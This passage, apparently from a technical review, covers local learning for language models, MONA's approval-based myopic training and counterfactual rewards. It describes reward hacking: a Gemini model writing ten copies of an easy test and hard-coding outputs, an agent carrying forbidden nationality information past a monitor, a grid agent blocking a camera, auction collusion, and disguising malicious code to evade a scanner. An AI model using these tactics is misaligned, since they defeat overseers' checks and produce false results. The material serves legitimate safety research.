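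Language models show a similar pattern. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) trained models of 125 million and 400 million parameters in up to four modules, each predicting the next token. The later modules barely improved on the first module's predictions, which the paper calls "representation myopia".

Safety researchers want training not to reward a module for its effects on later modules, so that it doesn't learn to manipulate them. The drawback is that the module isn't trained to produce outputs those later modules can use.

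### SOLO

*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reported the first billion-parameter language models pretrained with local learning. Its method changes one part of the auxiliary heads.

A language model ends in a readout, a matrix that turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens and vectors of length 2,048, it holds about 67 million numbers. Earlier methods gave each head a private readout. In SOLO, every head uses a read-only copy of the readout at the end of the network:

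z_k = τ_k · sg(W̄) · φ_k(h_k).

Here h_k is the output of module k, and φ_k is its head, normally two Transformer layers and a normalization step. W̄ is a copy of the final readout W from one training step earlier, and τ_k is a learned number that sets the scale of the scores z_k. The loss compares those scores with the true next token and trains module k along with φ_k and τ_k. Only the last module's loss trains W. The stop-gradient around W̄ prevents a local loss from changing the copy, but the local gradient still passes through the copy to the module. A second stop-gradient, on the module's input, prevents that gradient from reaching the previous module.

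To see what the copy changes, Yin and colleagues factor the gradient that reaches h_k:

end-to-end: M_kᵀ Wᵀ δ

local: J_kᵀ W_kᵀ δ_k

The right-hand factor is the residual, the error in the predicted scores. The middle factor is the readout, which turns this error into a direction in the space of vectors. The left-hand factor is the path, the derivative through whatever lies between h_k and the readout.

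| Training | Path | Readout | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | The later modules | Final readout | Final error |
| Private readouts | The module's own head | The head's own readout | The head's own error |
| SOLO | The module's own head | Copy of the final readout | The head's own error |

Leaving out the scale τ_k, the local gradient differs from the end-to-end gradient by exactly three terms:

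J_kᵀ(W_k − W)ᵀδ_k + J_kᵀWᵀ(δ_k − δ) + (J_k − M_k)ᵀWᵀδ.

SOLO removes the first term, apart from the one-step delay, and leaves the other two. This doesn't guarantee a better gradient, because the terms can cancel. Suppose each factor is a single number, with M = 2, W = 3 and δ = −1, so the end-to-end gradient is −6. A head with J = 1.5, a private readout of 1 and δ_k = −2 gives a local gradient of −3. The three terms are 6, −4.5 and 1.5, which add up to 3, the difference between the two gradients. Replacing the private readout with W removes the 6 and changes the local gradient to −9, which is also 3 away from −6.

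So the effect has to be measured. In a model with 40 million parameters, Yin and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average cosine was 0.32 with random readouts, 0.52 with private readouts and 0.70 with the shared copy.

They then trained 24-layer models on 15 billion tokens. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, followed by average accuracy on six tasks without task-specific training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses among, so lower is better.

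| Parameters | End-to-end | SOLO, two modules | SOLO, four modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04; 41.5% | 29.05; 41.5% | 31.19; 41.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61; 45.9% | 22.29; 45.4% | 23.59; 45.0% |
| 2 billion | 20.93; 46.1% | 21.57; 45.8% | 22.21; 45.3% |

With two modules, SOLO's perplexity was 3.6% higher than that of end-to-end training for the smallest model and 3.1% higher for the largest. With four modules, it was 11.2% higher for the smallest model and 6.1% higher for the largest. In language models, private readouts gave a higher perplexity than a shared readout wherever Yin and colleagues tried both. With two modules at 1.3 billion parameters, private readouts gave a perplexity of 22.73 and an average accuracy of 43.8%. In image classifiers, which choose among far fewer possible outputs, sharing had no consistent advantage.

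The comparison uses a fixed number of training tokens, but SOLO does more computation per token. The heads add 11–13% to that computation with two modules, and 31.5% with four modules at 2 billion parameters. The four-module version of the largest model needed 26.7 GB of memory per processor instead of 48.0 GB. This saving can also make training faster. On a 96-layer model spread over eight processors, SOLO ran up to 1.44 times as fast as the best standard pipeline schedule tested in the same experiment, though on the 24-layer models it was slower than that schedule at a fixed batch size.

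### Isolated gradients, shared aim

These results are good evidence that a large network can be trained without end-to-end gradients, but much weaker evidence about myopic components, because every SOLO module trains on the same target as the whole network. With its head attached, each module is a complete language model. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with four modules, the first module and its head reached a perplexity of 28.20, about the same as the entire 340-million-parameter model trained end-to-end.

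Suppose the company treats its test-writer in this way. It attaches a small, disposable code-writer to the test-writer and trains both on whether the disposable model's programs pass. No result from the real code-writer enters the test-writer's updates. But easy tests help any code-writer. If the disposable model passes 80% of easy sets and 20% of demanding ones, the slope of the expected reward is

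(0.8 − 0.2) p(1 − p) = 0.6 p(1 − p),

which is exactly the slope that outcome training gave with the real code-writer. The company has isolated the gradients and still gets easy tests, because its local loss contains the global goal.

SOLO's modules also receive information from downstream through the copied readout, W. Yin and colleagues call this copy a backward channel, since the last module's loss shapes W and W then shapes every head's gradient. They still count the modules as gradient-isolated, because the copied parameters summarize past batches and no module receives the derivative of a later loss with respect to its own output. That is a fair description of the gradients, but upstream updates still depend on downstream training, so SOLO would fail a check that rules out any such dependence.

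It is less clear how much information this channel could carry. A critic trained on the full return predicts how much downstream reward a particular output will bring, which is what a component needs in order to steer. The readout is less specific, and part of its benefit comes from giving all the modules the same coordinates. When the researchers rotated the copy differently for each module, which preserved its content but changed the coordinates, perplexity on the 40-million-parameter model rose from 70.1 to 77.4. Even a random matrix worked better when all the heads shared it. The trained content matters too, because in short training runs a readout taken from a finished SOLO model beat the live copy. The channel also works with infrequent updates, since refreshing the copy only once every 50 steps changed perplexity by at most 0.4%.

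None of this tests whether a module would steer. The model's predictions don't change the next word in a training document, and a module that made the last module's job easier would be doing what its designers wanted. A test of myopia needs a task where a module can raise the final score by doing its local job badly, as a module that writes tests can raise the pass rate by writing easy ones.

### Modules that never meet during training

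Fully separate training cuts the modules off from each other most completely, and here too the local targets end up carrying the global goal.

In *DiffusionBlocks* (Shing, Koyama and Akiba, 2025), each block receives the input and a noisy copy of the correct answer, and learns to recover the answer. Different blocks handle different amounts of noise. When the model is used, the first block starts from pure noise and the later blocks refine the first block's output. No block needs another block's output during training, but all of them are trained to predict the final answer. A 12-layer image classifier split into three blocks classified 59.30% of images correctly, compared with 60.25% when trained end-to-end. A text generator split into four blocks scored 0.82 for similarity to human writing, compared with 0.85 when trained end-to-end.

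Blocks that train well separately may not work together. In *ZeroGraph*, Ramadan, Siavoshian and colleagues (2026) trained each of four blocks of GPT-2 Large, an older language model, on its own denoising task. Every block's loss fell, but the assembled model was useless. Its loss on new text was 10.48 per token, compared with 3.63 for joint training, and it predicted 5.7% of tokens correctly, compared with 34.9%.

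Their repair uses a teacher, a finished model whose weights stay fixed. The engineers record the teacher's internal vectors at every boundary between blocks, and each new block learns to turn the vectors at its lower boundary into those at its upper boundary. Blocks trained separately this way worked together in models of up to 3.1 billion parameters. The largest had a loss of 1.30, between the teacher's 1.36 and the 1.23 of the base model it came from. In use, each block receives its predecessor's imperfect output instead of the teacher's vectors, but on a smaller model this mismatch hardly changed the loss.

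Ramadan and colleagues say the method only changes when and where training uses global information, and doesn't eliminate it. If end-to-end training adapted the teacher's early layers to its later ones, the new blocks copy that adaptation. For the company, this would be like training an isolated test-writer on examples from an older test-writer that had learned from pass rates. The new model would write easy tests even though it never saw a pass rate.

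### What freezing adds

After the company freezes its test-writer, results from the code-writer can't change the test-writer's weights by any route, whereas a stop-gradient blocks only one route. Freezing is also easy to check by comparing the test-writer's current weights with its weights when it was frozen.

If training is deterministic, an auditor could also retrain the upstream component with the downstream one absent. Identical weights would show that the downstream component did not affect the original run. Ramadan and colleagues stopped one block halfway through training, then resumed it without changing its finished neighbours. Its final state was bit-for-bit identical to that of an uninterrupted run, which suggests that the check is practical. But the check covers only the run itself, so it would miss outcome information already in the training data or targets.

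Freezing modules early usually lowers performance somewhat. In the image experiment by Löwe and colleagues, training each module to completion before starting the next gave 79.8% accuracy, against 81.9% for simultaneous training. Wang and colleagues found that the same change raised the error of a 110-layer classifier with two modules from 6.42% to 7.34%. Both groups suggest that the changing outputs of a module still in training act as noise that keeps later modules from fitting the training data too closely.

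Freezing also rules out SOLO's shared readout in a first training run. The first module would finish training before the last module started, so there would be no trained readout to copy. The designer would need one from an earlier complete run, and that readout would carry what the earlier run had learned from its final loss.

A more basic limit is that a frozen component can't adapt to the components downstream of it, although they can adapt to it. Moon and colleagues cite a proof, for restricted kinds of network, that joint training lets later layers correct mistakes in the features of earlier layers. Isolation prevents this correction even before freezing, and freezing makes any remaining mistakes permanent.

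The downstream component can also learn to exploit those mistakes, because freezing only stops the upstream component from adapting. Suppose the frozen test-writer only tests the median function on lists of odd length. A code-writer trained to pass those tests isn't rewarded for handling even lengths, where the median is the average of the two middle values. Its programs can be faulty and still have a high pass rate, even though the test-writer hasn't steered it.

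The natural fix is to retrain the test-writer, and the company would probably decide when and how to do so by looking at how the finished programs had performed. Periodic retraining of this kind lets the programs' performance influence the test-writer again, which freezing had prevented.

### How much of the goal a local objective contains

Local objectives differ in how much they contain of what the whole system is for.

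| Local objective | What it rewards | Share of the system's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Keeping enough to rebuild the input | None |
| InfoNCE | Keeping what neighbouring pieces share | None directly |
| Imitating a teacher | Matching a finished model's internal vectors | Whatever shaped the teacher |
| Final target through a head | Doing the whole task early | All of it |
| Task-specific score | Doing the component's own job | Only what the designer puts in |

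Wang and colleagues combine reconstruction with the label because a module trained only to preserve its input need not learn anything useful for the task. Reconstruction can work alone when the lower modules have already learned the task. In LoPT, Moon and colleagues' method for further training of finished language models, the last block trains on examples or rewards and the lower blocks only reconstruct their inputs. This keeps the outcome reward away from most of the network, but it isn't a way to train a network from scratch.

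InfoNCE worked for images and speech because the information shared by neighbouring pieces happened to be useful there. It has so far failed in language models. When Moon and colleagues trained a two-module model with InfoNCE alone, the local loss fell to about 0.28, compared with 8.3 for guessing. But the complete model's loss was 7.33, compared with 2.77 for end-to-end training. The vectors in a Transformer carry each token's position, and the module had learned to identify the correct candidate by position. The researchers then took the incorrect candidates from the same position in other documents and added next-token prediction to the objective. The module now identified the correct candidate partly by recognizing the document, and the model still did worse than with next-token prediction alone.

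A designer can also choose an objective that anticipates what later modules will need, without sending anything back from them. Moon and colleagues trained the first of four modules to predict the token after next as well as the next one, expecting this to preserve information for the layers above. At 400 million parameters, this reduced the gap in loss per token relative to end-to-end training from 0.075 to 0.062. Training all three lower modules this way widened the gap to 0.086. The researchers suggest that too few layers remain above the later modules to use the extra information.

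For capability, the ideal local objective is one that leads to the same first module as the global objective would. Duan and Príncipe define the set of optimal first modules as

Θ₁* = {θ₁ : some θ₂ makes (θ₁, θ₂) minimize L}.

They report a proof, for classifiers whose second module is a single linear layer, that every minimum of a local objective lies in Θ₁*. The objective pushes apart the vectors of examples from different classes. This is a strong guarantee if L measures what people want. But if L is the company's failure rate on its own tests, a test-writer in Θ₁* is one that helps to minimize failures, so the proof would show that isolated training produces easy tests.

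A task-specific score avoids this by leaving out the system's goal. One example is the earlier score for the share of faulty programs that the tests catch. Training on it made easy tests less likely. But someone has to know what the component's own job is. Nobody knows what a good intermediate vector looks like inside a neural network, which is one reason local learning uses the final target instead. A set of tests is easier to judge because a person can read it.

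## Rewarding each step by approval instead of by outcome

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) for agents that work in several steps. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, scores each step, including how useful it seems for later steps. For example, a person can judge how useful a set of tests looks before anyone writes a program to pass it. Training reinforces each step according to the overseer's score, regardless of the reward later steps receive.

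The method is a response to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not have wanted. Farquhar and colleagues separate hacks that fit in one step from hacks that need several. A chatbot that flatters its user commits a single-step hack, because one bad action is enough to earn the high reward. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn the high return only in combination. In the running example, a faulty median program fails demanding tests, and easy tests earn no pass reward until some program passes them, but the faulty program and the easy tests together get full marks.

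Multi-step hacks can be harder to catch, partly because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one. MONA is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks even when the overseer can't recognize them, but it offers no protection against single-step hacks.

### The two objectives

At step i, the agent faces a situation s_i, takes an action a_i and receives a reward r(s_i, a_i). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximizes

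r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …],

where the sum runs to the end of the episode. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. Myopic optimization keeps only the first term, which is the same as setting γ to 0.

An agent trained this way may learn very little, because many useful steps earn nothing when the agent takes them. MONA therefore adds a second reward to the current step and maximizes

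r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i).

The instantaneous reward, r_I, comes from the task. The approval, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can look any number of steps ahead, but it can't use observations of what the action led to. A single score can also serve as both r_I and r_A, as in the language-model experiments.

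MONA needs only a small change to ordinary training code. Farquhar and colleagues collect complete runs as usual, cut each run into one-step sub-episodes, add the approval reward, and apply the standard policy gradient. Each sub-episode ends before any later reward arrives, so a critic has no later value to predict and pass back.

Scoring every step is not enough if training also passes the final reward back to those steps. In the earlier comparison of four teams, the pass reward can outweigh a score that favours demanding tests if training adds the two together. Farquhar and colleagues make this criticism of process supervision, the common practice of scoring each step of an agent's work. When the final reward also reaches each step, the agent learns a process that looks good and also wins a high final score, by whatever means.

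In both language-model experiments, a single model takes both steps, so only the reward separates them. Training on the pass rate still changes the test-writer, because the two steps share weights. A company with two separate models could train the first with MONA's reward and so separate both the rewards and the weights.

### What each agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show which quantities affect which others. The diagram marks the agent's decision and the rewards the agent is trying to maximize. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. According to an earlier result, this incentive can exist exactly when a path of arrows in the diagram leads from the decision, through the quantity, to one of those rewards.

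An ordinary agent's action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the episode. Each of these states also affects a reward that the agent is maximizing, so by the theorem, the agent has a control incentive on all of these states and their rewards. A MONA agent has a control incentive only on the state its action produces and on the two rewards for that step. Its action still affects later states and rewards, but the agent is not maximizing those rewards at this step, and no arrow leads from the later states or rewards to anything it is maximizing.

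Ordinary training rewards the test-writer according to the pass rate, which its tests affect by shaping the program. MONA bases the reward only on the reviewer's mark for the tests. The tests still affect the pass rate, but the test-writer would gain no reward by steering it.

The proof is short once the diagram is in place, so the argument depends mostly on whether the diagram matches the real training set-up. The diagram has no arrow from later states to the approval. If the reviewer waits to see the program before marking the tests, that arrow exists and the incentive comes back. The diagram also leaves a path through the reviewer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a MONA agent has an incentive to make a human rater believe its action will turn out well.

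The theorem concerns the objective, so it can't rule out steering that comes from dispositions the model had before this training.

### Writing tests and then code

The first experiment is nearly the same as the running example. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem, writes ten tests, and then writes a program that should pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scores the tests. A test gets 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. The program's reward is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

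By design, the scorer doesn't measure how much of the problem the tests cover, so ten copies of one correct test get full marks. Both training methods use the same scores and differ only in that ordinary training also credits the tests with the program's reward.

Gemini was already good at problems like these, so to leave room for training to improve it, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They say this prompt probably affects what the model explores in subtle ways. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with its own trusted tests, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

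MONA produced better programs than ordinary training, scoring higher on the trusted tests. It scored lower on the model's own tests, which is close to inevitable because MONA doesn't optimize the total reward.

The transcripts show how the hack developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote reasonable programs, but the ordinary version's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of each word, it tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA version included whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary version answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, each with a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the call to the sorting function also made the program eight characters shorter, which raised the reward by 0.016. Later in training, it settled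 on repeating one test ten times and returning a constant.

MONA's scorer would have accepted those ten copies, but they would have earned no more reward than ten different correct tests, so training gave the MONA version no incentive to write them. This is the case described earlier, in which the local objective has a slope of zero between easy and demanding tests. The researchers confirmed that the MONA version also tried multi-step hacks during training, so it didn't avoid them merely because it had never encountered them.

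Broad tests therefore didn't come from the approval, which never rewarded breadth. They came from the model's existing habits, which MONA left alone.

### A summary and a decision

In the second experiment, the final reward is biased. An agent reads an invented loan application and writes a summary that should leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. A frozen Gemini model penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary, even an indirect one, by up to 1 point. The decision earns +1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 if it doesn't.

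The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the label every time. Cash flow, meaning whether the applicant's income exceeds their expenses, predicts it 70% of the time. An agent that follows the rules can therefore earn at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

on average, and a higher score means that information about nationality has reached the decision.

Across five seeds, ordinary training pushed the score above the 0.4 ceiling, while MONA's score levelled off near it. The average monitor penalty was below 0.002 for both, so the ordinarily trained agent had learned to write summaries that carried the forbidden information past the monitor. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the label the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's barely changed.

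The monitor mattered less than the design suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that penalties teach concealment, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two training methods.

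The researchers also tested whether the hack needed two steps. They gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and measured how much worse its decisions scored than the agent's own. Early in ordinary training the gap was small, so the hack depended mostly on the summary and was close to a single-step one. Later the gap grew, which means the agent's two steps had adapted to each other.

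In both tasks, the agent coordinates with itself. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a limit on what it could profitably pay and was guaranteed the higher limit in half the auctions. The researchers expected that ordinary training would teach the agents to collude by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes by exchanging their limits in messages, but then went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers call the result inconclusive and suspect the training set-up. So their evidence about MONA comes from steps taken by one agent and doesn't show what happens between separately trained agents.

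### How far ahead training should look

The third experiment uses a small grid instead of a language model, so the agent can be trained to look ahead any number of steps. On a four-by-four board, the agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves.

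The agent can cheat by pushing one box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes in the hole. Even if this takes all 50 moves, the agent earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while an honest run earns less than 1. Ordinary training therefore pushes the agent strongly toward cheating.

The researchers expressed what they want as a reward of +1 for the first box and −1 for each further one. They computed the best strategy for this reward and used that strategy's expected future score from each position as the approval. Adding random noise to these values simulates an overseer with poorer foresight.

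MONA and ordinary training are the two ends of a range. An agent with a horizon of h steps maximizes the rewards from the next h steps plus an approval for the position it has then reached:

r_I(i) + γ r_I(i+1) + … + γ^(h−1) r_I(i+h−1) + approval.

A fixed horizon h counts the next h rewards in full and gives no direct credit for later ones. MONA has h = 1, and ordinary training has an h as long as the episode. A discount factor also gives later rewards less weight, but it does so gradually and excludes them completely only if it is 0.

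Later rewards can still indirectly affect earlier steps when h is more than 1. If h is 2, training scores step 1 on the rewards from steps 1 and 2, and step 2 on the rewards from steps 2 and 3. The reward at step 3 therefore shapes what the agent does at step 2, which changes the expected score for actions at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues say the resulting dynamics are hard to predict but probably more benign than direct optimization over the whole episode.

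In the grid, the one-step agent with accurate approval did the job without blocking the camera, while agents with long horizons learned to block it. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave strong performance without hacking.

Very noisy approval can also make hacking worse. An agent with no approval avoided the hack more reliably than one with very noisy approval, though it needed a longer horizon to learn the task. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons became safe because the hack took more steps. MONA is for cases where the designer can't measure hacking and so can't pick the longest safe horizon from results like these. Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative guess at the horizon instead.

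Small neural networks trained on the grid also showed the same contrast between the methods, in ten trials of each. Starting from a network that always blocked the camera, MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it needed to teach the honest strategy from scratch. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't merely keep an agent from discovering the hack.

A shorter horizon doesn't always reduce hacking. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent chooses between a path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and a path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path, because 1 is more than −1, and gets 91 in total. An agent that looks two steps ahead picks the second, because its first two rewards add up to 9 rather than −9, and gets −91. Similarly, a short-sighted agent can carry out a long hack by accident if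 the first steps happen to be well rewarded on their own. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, because long strategies that look good but are secretly bad should be hard to find by accident.

### Where the approval comes from

The choice of overseer largely determines how much safety MONA adds. Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval by how much they depend on real outcomes. More dependence should bring higher measured rewards but less safety. The table applies their ranking to the company's test-writer.

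| Source of approval | What the reviewer would do |
|---|---|
| The overseer's own plan | Ask whether these tests would help the reviewer to write a good program |
| The overseer's forecast for the agent | Estimate how useful the tests will be to the code-writer, without seeing any code |
| A stronger forecaster | Leave this estimate to a prediction market or a research team |
| The real outcome | Wait for the program and calculate the tests' share of its reward |

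Basing approval on simulated outcomes, such as the results of running a frozen model on the agent's output, falls between using a stronger forecaster and using the real outcome.

Basing approval on the overseer's own plan is among the safest choices, but the agent can then learn only steps that the overseer could have followed through themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect the overseer's forecast for the agent to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making one, and they describe the approval in their language-model experiments as this type. That approval was much narrower than a forecast, since it covered only whether tests were correct or whether a summary mentioned nationality.

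A stronger forecaster lets the agent learn more, but it may detect things that the overseer misses. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the forbidden information in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would see only the high price, approve the summary and unknowingly reward the hack. At the bottom of the table, MONA is effectively ordinary reinforcement learning.

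Training doesn't need approval immediately, so an overseer could in principle spend weeks on a single step. The agent could also explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it. Farquhar and colleagues say in their introduction to the method that this would let an agent use strategies no human had thought of, provided it could explain why they would work. Explaining its actions also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the overseer of something false, which is a single-step hack.

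### An overseer that has to learn

In the grid, the researchers could calculate the approval exactly, which is rarely possible elsewhere. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval learned from examples. Heath first confirmed the published difference between ordinary training and MONA using the original runs' results, which Farquhar and colleagues had released, without repeating the experiment. The agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With exact approval, MONA's agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

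Heath then trained two simple classifiers on examples of moves in particular positions. One estimated the probability that a move came from an honest run, and the other the probability that it came from a hacking run. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained on this approval never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This result provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained these agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has had little chance to learn to cheat. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, the hack, or neither. Heath also trained the classifiers on examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant to work for overseers who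 can't recognize a hack.

### Whether foresight brings the incentive back

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who questioned the value of myopic training in 2020. He argued that for an agent to learn anything useful over many steps, the approval it receives must reflect the distant consequences of each action. The agent can then get more approval by working out those consequences itself, so it could end up making the same long-term plans as an agent trained on outcomes.

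There is a formal version of this. Let M(s, a) be any approval function, and let s′ be the situation that follows action a. Now define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. An agent trained in the ordinary way on R has the same best behaviour as a myopic agent trained on M.

For the test-writer, take γ = 1 and the approvals used earlier, 0.3 for easy tests and 0.7 for demanding ones. Let the best available approval at the coding step be the pass rate, 0.9 after easy tests and 0.3 after demanding ones. The formula subtracts this later approval from the approval of the tests, so easy tests get a reward of 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 and demanding tests get 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The coding step then adds back 0.9 or 0.3, so the totals equal the original approvals of 0.3 and 0.7.

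So training on one step at a time doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because what the approval is based on also matters. Approval based on accurate forecasts of the pass rate would still favour easy tests, as in the earlier example of a reviewer who guesses how smoothly the job will go. Farquhar and colleagues similarly prove that if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible strategy would earn, MONA finds a strategy that is optimal for the ordinary reward. They offer this as evidence that MONA need not sacrifice performance. But when the ordinary reward has a loophole, the optimal strategy may well be the hack.

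The objection also applies to manipulation of the overseer. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda, is influenced by it and gives the first paragraph a higher score. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but it may not be detailed enough to train the agent for difficult work. For example, an agent building a rocket needs approval for choosing particular bolts months before anyone can see whether they fit.

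The supervisor could watch the whole episode before scoring each action separately. This would give the supervisor much better evidence, just as a speech is easier to judge after the audience has reacted. But later events could then affect the approval, so an agent could again gain by arranging what the supervisor will see.

One reply is that mistakes affect fewer actions under myopic training. If a reward function wrongly gives a large bonus for one situation, ordinary training reinforces every action that helps the agent reach it, however many steps earlier. If an overseer wrongly approves of one action, myopic training reinforces only that action. A dangerous long-term plan would need the overseer to approve of every step that doesn't pay off by itself, including the strange ones. This argument is persuasive if the overseer's mistakes are independent, but much less so if one false belief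 affects all of its forecasts, because that belief can lead it to wrongly approve of step after step of the same plan.

Farquhar and colleagues rely mainly on the limits of the overseer's understanding, which they treat as an advantage. They want the agent to learn only long-term strategies whose value the overseer can see in advance. A clever agent may know of a trick that the overseer would never notice, but at each step the trick earns no extra approval and probably takes some effort.

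The company's case suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. A reviewer who asks "will the code pass?" brings the whole incentive back, but asking "will this lead to a better program?" avoids that, even though both questions are about the future. The company can't answer the second question from its own results, because it measures quality by the tests, but it can ask a reviewer before any code exists. So approval helps when the overseer forecasts what people actually want, and does it well enough to teach the task. Ngo's objection is strongest for long and difficult projects, where the overseer would have to predict in great detail or defer to a stronger forecaster.

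The experiments don't settle this. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the approval needed almost no foresight. In the grid experiment, the researchers calculated the approval from a reward that already ruled out the hack. None of the experiments required an overseer to make long-range, fallible forecasts about an agent that might influence those forecasts.

### Hacks that fit in one step

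Whether a hack takes one step or several depends on where the designer draws the boundaries between steps. If the model wrote the tests and the program in a single response, they would count as one step, and MONA would train both on the pass rate. The model could then again learn to write ten copies of an easy test.

Even with the boundary in place, the program written in the coding step can check which test it is facing and return the expected answer without solving the problem. This hack earns full marks immediately, so MONA rewards it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect than multi-step ones, and they recommend combining MONA with other methods of oversight. They also advise keeping each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. For a very capable agent, such steps might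 have to be extremely short.

They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, where developers could usually find and correct reward hacks, but they warned against using a monitor's score as part of an ordinary reward. In their example, an agent trained to make money starts sending malicious code by email, and a scanner catches it. If training penalizes the agent for each alarm but still rewards the profit, the agent may learn to disguise the code. Under MONA, disguising the code would earn reward only if the overseer thought it was a good idea, and an overseer who had never thought of this trick would have no reason to approve of it.

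## Scoring an output with the downstream components held fixed

Approval keeps downstream results out of a component's score by relying on someone's judgement of the output. A designer without a reliable judge can instead try to compute the score by running the rest of the system on the output with the downstream components held fixed. The designer hopes that the upstream component then gains nothing by influencing those components.

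Whether this works depends on whether the company fixes the code-writer's weights or its output. The weights change only when the company trains the code-writer, but the output changes with every set of tests. If the company fixes only the weights, the code-writer still reads the tests and writes a program to suit them. If the company fixes the output, the score uses the same default program whatever the tests contain.

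### Fixed weights or a fixed output

Suppose the test-writer can produce three sets of tests. Set A is the best in itself. Set B is slightly worse, but the present code-writer gets a higher reward when it works from B. Set C is also slightly worse and brings no extra reward now, but retraining the code-writer on C would raise its reward on later jobs. The possible scores are

joint: q(a) + v(y(a)) + g(a)

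fixed weights: q(a) + v(y(a))

fixed output: q(a) + v(ȳ).

Here q(a) is the direct quality of tests a, y(a) is the program the code-writer writes for them, v is the value of a program, and g(a) is the gain from retraining. The default program ȳ has a value of 1. With invented figures:

| Tests | q(a) | v(y(a)) | g(a) | Joint | Fixed weights | Fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
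| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

The joint score selects C, scoring with the code-writer's weights fixed selects B, and scoring with its output fixed selects A. Fixing the weights removes the gain from shaping what the code-writer learns, but not the gain from steering what it does with its current weights. Fixing the output removes both gains.

Fixing the weights often has less effect than it seems to. If the test-writer trains on each job's reward separately, that reward comes before any retraining, so C's 4 points never enter the update. They count only if the reward covers several jobs, or if the company runs several test-writers for months and keeps the one whose system did best.

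The last column of the table assumes that the default program is worth the same whatever the tests are, which is false if its worth is measured by its pass rate. Suppose the default is the faulty median program that returns the first number in the list. It passes easy tests and fails demanding ones, so the pass rate is still higher with easy tests even though the program never changes. To get the last column, the company would have to hold the whole pass reward constant, for example by running the default program on a separate set of trusted tests.

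### Difference rewards

Most counterfactual scores in machine learning do the opposite and give each component more precise feedback on how it affected the final result. Around 2000, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center were studying groups of learning agents that share one overall goal, G. If every agent receives G as its reward, each one has trouble learning what its own action contributed, because all the other agents' actions also affect G.

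*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* proposed rewarding an agent by comparing the actual world with one in which the agent had never existed. It called this the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. The general form is now known as a difference reward:

D_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − G(c_i, a_−i),

where a_i is agent i's action, a_−i stands for everyone else's actions, and c_i is a default action for agent i.

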